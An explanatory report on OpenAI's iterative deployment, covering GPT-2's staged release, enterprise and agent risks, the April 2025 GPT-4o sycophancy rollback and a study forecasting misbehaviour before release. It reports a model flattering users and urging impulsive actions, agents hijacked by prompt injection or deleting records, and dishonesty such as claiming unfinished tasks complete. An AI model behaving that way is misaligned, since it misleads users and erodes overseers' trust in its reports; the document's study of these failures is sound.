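# Iterative deployment of frontier AI models and safety problems in enterprise adoption

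## How frontier models reach the public and large organisations

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. These companies usually release their models in steps, watch how people use them, and apply what they learn to the next release. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, and since at least 2022 it has presented the practice as a way to make AI safer.

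People use "iterative deployment" for two practices. In iterative deployment proper, the developer (the company that trains the model) releases one model, learns from its use, and applies the lessons to the next. In staged release, the developer gives a single model to a small group first and to larger groups later. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) defines staged release this way, and gives the example of outside auditors and expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) getting access before the general public.

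A developer can deploy iteratively without staging its releases, by shipping a new model every few months and opening each one to everybody on the first day. It can also stage a release without deploying iteratively, by widening access to one model over a year and carrying nothing over to its successor. Staged release limits a fault to few people, whereas iterative deployment without stages exposes everyone to it, and the lesson benefits the users of the next model.

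### Who can see the model, and who can stop it

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) set out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. She argued that each move towards openness makes outside auditing and research easier but risks harder to control. Among the systems she tracked from 2018 to 2022, the more powerful language models tended to be near the closed end, especially those from large companies. Even near that end, a model released through the usual commercial route passes through several organisations before reaching users.

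The developer's own staff are the first to use a frontier model. During this internal deployment, the developer can record everything and pause or retrain the model without asking anyone, while outsiders may not know that the model exists. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems" (reported in Fortune, 2026), and at this stage those people work for the company.

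Selected testers get access next. They can report whatever behaviour they manage to provoke, but the developer decides whether to change or stop the model, and also who gets to test it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that testers may believe they will lose their early access if they share unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the testers instead. A board would also widen the range of uses that testing uncovers, though the paper concedes that staged release may still miss some.

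A consumer app such as ChatGPT gives the developer about as much control over a model as it can have after public release. The model runs on the developer's servers, and the public types messages and reads the replies. The developer can keep a record of the conversations, change the model or its filters for all users at once, and roll the model back to an earlier version after a fault. Each user sees only their own conversations, and Solaiman notes that this kind of hosting leaves outside researchers with little to examine.

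The developer's programming interface (API) lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive the reply. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI explained that it offers its most capable models through its own services and its API because it can then monitor for misuse and act on it. The academic term is structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to the researcher Toby Shevlane: a controlled interface through which the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. Practical tools include reviewing each customer's intended use and limiting the volume of requests, both mentioned in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). According to a footnote there, the "user" of the API may be the company that builds an application or the person who uses it. The developer receives the text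 either way, but it may not know who wrote it or what happens to the answer.

Cloud resellers such as Microsoft and Amazon add another layer between developer and customer by selling access to AI models alongside computing power. The reseller holds the customer's contract, handles billing and often keeps the records of use, so how much the developer sees depends on its agreement with the reseller. The developer can still withdraw a model or supply a corrected one, but it may have to do so through the reseller, and it may not be able to decide on its own to cut off a suspicious customer.

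The customer organisation, at the end of the route, is a company or public body that uses the model in its own work or builds it into a product. It writes the model's standing instructions, chooses which data the model can read, grants its permissions, and can switch the feature off. It can usually change the underlying model only through adjustments the developer offers. Some customers also obtain zero data retention, under which the developer does not store their inputs and outputs after processing them. The developer, which knows the model best, may therefore see very little of its use in places where a failure would be expensive, while the customer has only limited knowledge of how the model came to behave as it does.

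All of this assumes that the developer keeps the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on servers that it or a partner controls. Once people can download the weights, no one can recall them, and Solaiman notes that users can then weaken or disable the safety controls. Her example of a failed staged release is Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. The company first released a hosted version, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

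### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text, in February 2019. It was weak compared with later models. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recalls that it could produce several coherent paragraphs but that longer outputs often collapsed into gibberish. OpenAI nonetheless published only the smallest of four versions because people might use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email, or automate abuse on social media, according to Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

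The versions of GPT-2 differed in their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. OpenAI released the 124-million-parameter version in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Larger versions tended to write more coherently, so findings about a small one could inform the decision whether to release the next. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger versions under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. GPT-2's release therefore partly fits both definitions. The public received successively larger models, as in iterative deployment, while access to the largest widened from a few partners to everyone, as in staged release.

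During the nine months of GPT-2's staged release, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text. The scores rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 and then 6.91 for the two larger ones, and OpenAI cited the small last increase as a reason to release the largest model. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but it had written in August that a detector in real use would probably need to reach 99.9% to 99.99%.

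Staff also monitored public forums for signs of misuse. They found people discussing spam and phishing but no one writing the code for it, and in November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-backed groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive, and were also the hardest to observe. The monitoring is therefore much better evidence about misuse by amateurs than by professionals.

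OpenAI meant each stage to be a real decision point. In August it said that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan for the last one. But its power to decide was shrinking, because a delay by one developer helps only until others catch up, and in 2019 that took months. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes one independent researcher who announced that he would publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI; according to Solaiman and colleagues, he changed his mind after talking with other researchers. Another group did publish a similar model. By November other organisations had released larger language models, and OpenAI said that it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

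OpenAI published GPT-2 as downloadable weights, so it could not withdraw a version after releasing it. It still controlled only the sizes it had not yet released. That changed in June 2020, when OpenAI opened its API and offered GPT-3, the next model in the series, to a small private group. The company could now observe use directly and revoke access.

ChatGPT followed in 2022. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a free research preview and the latest step in its "iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems". In the announcement, OpenAI listed known faults, such as plausible but wrong answers, and asked users to report harmful outputs, with a contest that offered up to $500 in API credits. Although OpenAI had years of experience with earlier models, it opened the preview to the public from the start, so this iterative deployment involved little staged release.

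The scale of uptake surprised the company. According to an account that Willison (2023) quoted, many employees, including some in safety functions, did not realise that the launch had happened. Some of those who knew bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The product reached one million users within five days. The episode suggests that a developer cannot predict how people will take up its product, so a release planned as a small experiment can become a very large one.

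### OpenAI's argument for releasing in steps

OpenAI gave its fullest defence of iterative deployment in early 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. Alignment means that a model acts in line with human values, instructions and intent. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, to arrive as a sudden leap. If so, the only way to prepare would be to practise on today's weak systems with "outsized caution", which is how the company now described its handling of GPT-2. It had since come to see the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

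The argument needs several premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Real use reveals problems that tests miss, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 is good evidence of this. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code. It says it then stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of the model's outputs because it thought long misleading articles were the danger. A pilot study showed that the caps made little difference to the number of policy violations, and the company came to think that short posts might be the greater risk. Laboratory tests were unlikely to correct the original assumption. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal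 use of a new model had exposed failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

This evidence comes from OpenAI's accounts of its own work. It shows that deployment reveals some failures that testing misses, but not that it reveals most of them or reveals them soon enough. Solaiman adds that harms can be hard to trace back to a system once it is in use.

Another premise is that society gets time to adapt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition lets people and institutions understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adjust the economy and put regulation in place. The GPT-2 team had hoped, more modestly, that nine months would help the public learn to mistrust what it reads a little more. The premise is plausible, but OpenAI offers few measurements to support it. It also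 holds only if the gaps between models are long enough for schools, courts or companies to respond.

The third premise is that early failures are small enough to correct. Altman wanted society to work out its preferences "while the stakes are relatively low", and to deploy weaker systems first to minimise situations with only one chance to get things right. The rest of the argument depends on this premise, because learning from failures in public is a reasonable policy when they are embarrassing but a poor one when they are catastrophic. OpenAI has said that the premise will not hold for ever. In its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out its rules for assessing dangerous abilities, the company wrote that "models' own limitations" had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. It expected systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm to arrive soon, and safety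 to depend then on safeguards, the measures around a model that prevent, detect or stop harmful use or behaviour.

### The objections

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the 2025 statement but criticised its account of history. Nolan reported him as saying that the release of GPT-2 was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. Brundage said that OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts thanked the company for its caution. He wrote that none of this caution rested on the idea of AGI as a sudden leap.

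The documents from 2019 support Brundage's account. The worries about fake news, impersonation and automated abuse concerned GPT-2 itself, and a person could hold them under any theory of how AGI arrives. Brundage was the second-listed author of the GPT-2 report, so he is not neutral, but he knew the reasoning at first hand. His larger concern was that if OpenAI remembers its caution over GPT-2 as a mistake, the next person who urges delay will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and otherwise the company will "just keep shipping". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

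Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He said some of OpenAI's systems might differ greatly from earlier ones, and he was not convinced that each step would have little effect. OpenAI partly answers this in its statement, where it concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The concession is sensible, but it weakens the statement's central claim.

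In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that making models available was helpful on balance at the time, given proper precautions, but disputed that progress is smooth enough to rely on. He saw GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 as plausible cases in which new things suddenly became possible. He believed that the most important jumps are still to come, and that the dangerous kind is one in which old safety methods stop working just as the model becomes capable enough for the failure to matter. He thought the two would quite likely coincide, since greater capability is a main cause of both. In that case, waiting for visible harm before acting on a rapidly growing technology would mean acting too late. He concluded that iterative deployment can be great "if and only if you use it in part to ...".

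OpenAI's 2025 statement lists what the company might do if a model's risks outweighed its benefits: confine it to a controlled setting, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself. For deployment criteria, it refers to the Preparedness Framework, which it describes in terms of evaluations made before release. Such evaluations cannot establish which discoveries in actual use should halt the next model. In July 2026, OpenAI could at least point to a case in which it had paused a model in limited internal use after seeing it misbehave. Pausing a model that paying customers have built their work around would be much harder.

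Competition adds pressure in the same direction. Mowshowitz called ChatGPT a "starting gun" that set off a surge of interest and spending on AI, and argued that when one company releases models as soon as they are ready, others start to do the same. If he is right, releases meant to give people time to adapt can leave them with less of it. OpenAI's commercial interest also makes its reasoning hard for outsiders to judge. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarked that learning from products in use fits the company's commercial strategy well. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, told Nolan that the statement was an excuse to release systems without testing them properly in isolation.

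OpenAI argued in 2022 that safety and commercial value often coincide, because customers overwhelmingly preferred models trained to follow their intentions, though it admitted that the two would sometimes conflict. It largely accepts the concern about a race. In his post, Altman listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the costs that could lead OpenAI to change its plans for continuous deployment, and in its 2023 post the company called for global governance so that nobody cuts corners to get ahead. More recently, in *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI described an organisation through which the world could take coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed. These replies rely on governments and international bodies for the remedy, and OpenAI does not explain in them what it will do while no such body exists.

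Some failures are irreversible. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before the developer has fully mitigated them. Mowshowitz distinguished between open and closed iterative deployment. He argued that a developer that keeps the weights can release more aggressively and still be responsible, because it has better options if something goes wrong. OpenAI could not turn off the versions of GPT-2 it had already published, so he was too generous in treating that release as a case of testing a theory "while still being able to turn the damn thing off". The distinction still seems right, and it favours the way most frontier developers now work. But keeping the weights only protects against further harm from the same model. A developer can shut down a hosted model within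 minutes, but it cannot undo what the model has already helped someone to do.

### What changes with business use and agents

*The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's products reached more than one billion weekly active users and 2.5 million businesses in September 2026. The business figure is hard to interpret because Friar does not distinguish a shop with one subscription from a bank that runs its customer service on the model, or divide the company's revenue between consumers and businesses. According to Friar, each research advance feeds ChatGPT, the company's coding tools and the applications that others build on the API, so a new model reaches customers through products they already use. She also writes that outside developers build for needs that OpenAI "would not have identified" itself. This is a commercial strength, but it also means that some of the most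 consequential uses are ones the developer never thought to test.

Use is also shifting from chatbots towards agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps by using software tools. A chatbot returns text, so its mistakes normally cause damage only if a person believes them and acts on them. An agent can open files, run commands, send messages and alter records, so its mistakes take effect as it makes them.

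How much damage an agent can do depends heavily on its access, which the customer grants. The same model may be harmless if it can read only a single folder and dangerous if it has an administrator's password. Security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access its task requires. The developer can recommend this rule but cannot see whether a customer follows it. When testing a model before release, the developer also has to guess the context in which it will be used, the tools attached to it and the other systems it will interact with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier systems whose abilities depend on these factors.

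Agents also read material that neither the developer nor the customer wrote. An incoming email or a shared document can carry a prompt injection, text written so that the model treats it as an instruction. A plain chatbot will probably just give a strange answer, but an agent with access to a mailbox might forward the emails in it.

Supervision becomes harder as tasks grow longer. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it added monitoring that covers the whole course of a task. Friar reports that agents used by OpenAI's research staff put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. According to Fortune, more than half of these agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. An ordinary company has less expertise than OpenAI but the same incentive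 to let agents work alone. Mowshowitz expected businesses to take humans out of the loop once the humans stopped contributing.

An agent's mistakes are also harder to correct than a chatbot's. When a chatbot misbehaves, the developer can restore the previous version and users get better answers the same day. Rolling back an agent's model changes only what the agent does next. If the agent has already deleted records from a production system (the live software and data that an organisation and its customers depend on), the developer has no copy to restore, and recovery depends on whether the customer kept backups that the agent could not reach.

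## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the limits of user feedback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began to withdraw the update four days later because the model had started to flatter people and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that sycophantic models may produce answers that look preferable to human raters but are no better. This failure was among the easiest for a developer to correct because OpenAI kept the weights and the chatbot only returned text.

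### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI told users that GPT-4o would be better at choosing when to save memories and at solving scientific and mathematical problems, and mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". By 26 April he had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for heaping on praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

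Users noticed the change straight away. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

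OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and had decided by Sunday 27 April that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which is the quickest repair because it leaves the weights alone. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) showed that the old prompt had told the model to adapt to the user as the conversation went on. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, blamed the prompt for "unintended behavior effects" and said that the company had found an antidote. The new prompt seems to have helped, but OpenAI still began a full rollback on Monday. One plausible reason, offered by the former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin, is that instructions alone cannot switch off a tendency that training has put into the weights. The rollback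 took about 24 hours, reaching free users first and paying users during Tuesday 29 April.

Some business customers may never have received the update. Neowin (2025) reported that it was not yet available through the API, whereas The Decoder described an API option that always points to the newest ChatGPT version. A company that builds on one of OpenAI's dated versions, which stay the same, avoids such unexpected changes, but OpenAI then can't learn from that company's use how the newer version behaves.

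OpenAI responded within days to a fault that surfaced in real use, as iterative deployment intends, but the version it restored had the same fault in a milder form. Staff called the April update HH and the restored version, from late March, GG. In his post of 27 April, Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

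The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The update lasted less than a week, so it is very unlikely to explain most of these cases, and the count does not show how often the chatbot caused the crisis. Still, in March, before the update, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from users who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress. GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, arrived in August. OpenAI caught the obvious form of the problem in three days but took about five months to replace the default model that had the subtler form, and much of the harm from that delay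 fell on vulnerable users.

### How approval becomes a training signal

OpenAI builds a ChatGPT model from a pre-trained base model in two stages. It first trains the model on examples of good responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the training system rates them and adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rated responses more likely. The ratings come from several reward signals, which OpenAI combines, giving each a weight. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it.

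The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. There was a sensible case for this, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because users know at once whether an answer is pleasant but often cannot tell whether it is right.

In a hypothetical example, a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model produces one candid answer and one flattering answer. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and another for approval, and its total reward is a weighted average of the two scores.

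| Answer | Accuracy | Approval | Total with weights of 75% accuracy, 25% approval | Total with weights of 55% accuracy, 45% approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Training pushes the model towards candour under the first weighting and towards flattery under the second, although accuracy still counts for more than half of the total and neither answer has changed. The ranking flips when the weight on accuracy falls below 60%. Suppose two engineers each move ten percentage points of weight from accuracy to approval. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, by 0.76 to 0.72. Only the combination reverses the order, so a team that tested each change separately would miss the reversal.

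According to OpenAI, the update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial individually. The company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that internal teams also identified the weight given to exchanges that users liked as the cause. Feedback is thus the best-supported cause, but OpenAI has not published the weights, and outsiders cannot work out how much the other changes contributed.

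### What the checks before release showed

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which ran the model on prepared questions before any user saw it, generally had good results, including on behaviour. The company then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. The version called HH stood out among the candidates. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

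The A/B test was a small staged release, and its results were misleading. OpenAI says the measures it uses in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences, and usage patterns. It had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up, so a good result on that measure confirmed that the training had worked, but not that thumbs-up was a good target. Testing with more users would not have helped, because the error was in what OpenAI measured.

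The warning came from OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Its members talk to each candidate model and judge it for themselves, in what the company calls a "vibe check", and they thought that HH felt off. Accounts differ on how specific they were. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had more or less identified the fault before release and decided that favourable numbers outweighed it.

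None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations could have settled the argument, because none measured sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests of hallucination (confident invention) and deception mainly to track progress. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so the omission is hard to attribute to a lack of scientific knowledge.

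In its second account, OpenAI called the decision to launch "the wrong call" and changed its release rules. Hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems would count as possible reasons to block a launch. The company committed to blocking launches based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

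The rule about testers' impressions matters most because it addresses the decision that went wrong. It is also the hardest for outsiders to verify, since a launch that OpenAI blocks internally normally leaves no public trace. The promise about limitations is easier to check, and the release note for a June 2025 update to ChatGPT's voice mode listed some. That month OpenAI also rolled back a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, within a week, after automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. Such monitoring works for faults that someone has already defined. OpenAI has since tried to predict a new model's behaviour from earlier traffic, a method that depends less on users' approval.

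The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal is compatible with the new rules, but it recreates the conflict between usage figures and testers' judgement, which OpenAI resolved in April by favouring the usage figures.

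### Selection as a hidden reward

OpenAI deliberately trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but users' preferences can also enter training without anyone deciding that they should. People share the outputs they like, and developers collect that text from the web and train the next model on it. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies this loop on a small scale and notes that GPT-3.5 was trained on web data that included text people had produced with GPT-3 and chosen to publish.

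Their experiment used Qwen3 4B, a small language model, and three kinds of planning puzzle. In Blocksworld the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks. In Rovers it directs vehicles that analyse rocks and take pictures on Mars, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes to target squares without trapping them in corners. The researchers generated 1,000 tasks of each kind. The model attempted all of them, and a program called VAL, standing in for the users, checked whether each plan reached its goal. The researchers discarded the failed plans and kept only the shortest solution to each task. They then fine-tuned the model on the solutions kept from all generations so far and had the new version attempt the same tasks, for five generations in all.

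| Puzzle | Tasks solved by the original model | After one generation | After five generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52 | 110 | 154 |
| Rovers | 41 | 131 | 206 |
| Sokoban | 33 | 58 | 97 |

These are averages over three runs. The later models had learnt more than tidier formatting. In Blocksworld, the original model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35. Most of the improvement came from selecting good outputs for training. When the researchers repeated the Blocksworld experiment and trained on every output, the fifth generation solved only 79 tasks, despite having 4,017 training examples compared with 356 in the selective version.

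Each generation was tested on the same tasks that had supplied its training data, so some of the improvement may be better recall of solutions already found. Recall cannot explain all of the improvement, because a task enters the training data only after some generation has solved it. Even the best models failed on about four tasks in five.

Corrêa and colleagues also prove that training on selected outputs is a special case of reinforcement learning. Their proof uses REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes each output more likely in proportion to its reward. Suppose that a model makes $N$ attempts, giving answer $y_i$ to task $x_i$ and receiving reward $R_i$. Write $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives that answer. REINFORCE changes the parameters in the direction

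$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where the term after $R_i$ is the direction that makes answer $y_i$ more likely. Let the reward be 1 for an answer that someone keeps and 0 for one that they discard. The discarded answers then drop out of the sum. What remains is the update that ordinary fine-tuning on the kept answers would make, apart from a constant factor equal to the share of answers kept. Anyone who selects outputs for the next model to learn from is therefore setting a reward, whether or not they know that they are training anything.

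The proof also covers data from older generations, where a kept answer gets more weight if the older model was more likely to give it than the current model is. Training on this data can therefore keep reinforcing habits that users once approved of, even after the model has begun to lose them.

This reward raises a safety concern because nobody specified it explicitly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer can design the reward signals to include safety constraints, but in the loop that Corrêa and colleagues describe, the reward comes only from the choices of many users and could push the model against its safety training. Biases in the selection might also accumulate over the generations. The researchers argue for these risks but did not test them. Their experiment had no safety training to erode, and they did not measure harmful behaviour.

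The planning tasks resemble the GPT-4o case in that selecting among a model's outputs makes the next version more like the ones chosen. But VAL accepts a plan only if it works, so selection makes the model more competent, while a thumbs-up shows only that a user was pleased. OpenAI's reward was also less hidden than the one in the paper, since the company knowingly added the thumbs signal to others, but it misjudged what that signal would favour. A closer experiment would replace VAL with a judge that sometimes prefers a pleasing but faulty plan, and measure how quickly later generations got worse. The paper is good evidence that selection is powerful, since a few hundred chosen examples roughly tripled the model's score in Blocksworld, but it is only weak evidence of where selection leads when the judges are users.

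### Removing GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT as each account received GPT-5. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period and that old conversations would open in a GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI wanted to spare people from having to choose among many models. There was also a safety argument for the change, because the company had written a few days earlier that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

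Users complained immediately, and on 8 August Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again by default, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) linked the reversal to lost customers as well as angry posts.

Two studies help explain the strength of the protest, which users organised under the name Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) identifies two kinds of dependence: some people had built GPT-4o into their working routines, and others had formed a bond with it and felt grief and betrayal when it was removed. Being denied a choice then turned private grievances into a protest about fairness. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that about 30% of classifiable posts concerned people's experiences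 with the model and their trust in the company. Both studies describe people who protested, so they provide little evidence of how common such attachment was among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

In April, OpenAI withdrew a four-day-old version, and people went back to the one they had used the week before. In August, it withdrew a model that they had used for 15 months, and had to reverse the decision within about a day. Paying users then kept access for another six months to a model that OpenAI considered weaker at recognising distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts agreed GPT-5 was safer, while some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the feedback from the protest "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2", including their personality and the controls for warmth.

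On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. That gave users fifteen days, which is short for "plenty of notice". The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which is 100,000 people for every hundred million users. If that percentage includes free users, who had been unable to choose GPT-4o since August, it understates demand among those who could. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some of the remaining users were building their own substitutes by February.

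OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gave Business, Enterprise and Edu customers more time, until 3 April, to move the custom GPTs (tailored assistants) they had built on GPT-4o, and left the model available in the API. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further retirements from ChatGPT, with 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3.

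## Forecasting a new model's failures from earlier conversations: OpenAI's GPT-5 study

A prepared test can find only the faults that someone thought to test for, and OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method the company has since tried, called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes conversations that people had with the current model, has the next model answer the last message in each, and counts the failures. If the method works, a developer can learn before a release some of what it would otherwise learn only after the public starts using the model.

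### The five steps

Suppose that model Y is in use and the developer wants to know how a candidate, model X, would behave in its place.

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to that message, which they call the prefix, and remove everything after it.
2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
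3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kind to their list, fix a grading instruction for each, and have a grader model count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. If the developer releases X, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with it and report how far off the forecast was.

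In the study's notation, $X \to Y$ stands for the simulated conversations in which model X answers prefixes from model Y's conversations. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's users. For a category of misbehaviour $c$, $r_c(X \to Y)$ is the predicted rate, and $r_c(X)$ is the realised rate that the graders find once X is in use.

To compare two rates, Williams and colleagues use a symmetric factor:

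$$\max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of two. The ratio is unusable when a count is zero, so the researchers first convert $K$ cases among $N$ replies into a rate of $(K + \tfrac{1}{2})/(N + 1)$.

The simulation stops after one reply, but in real use X's answer affects what the user writes next, and some harms build up over a long exchange. In preliminary experiments, the researchers simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

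### A forecast made without seeing the outcome

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 come from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All are from the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering. The four deployments allow three forecasts, one for each model after GPT-5. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective, so the GPT-5.4 forecast is the main test of the method.

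The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have completed an unfinished task. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies. Using one grader makes the two rates comparable, but any fault the grader cannot recognise will be missing from both, so the forecast will look accurate despite the omission.

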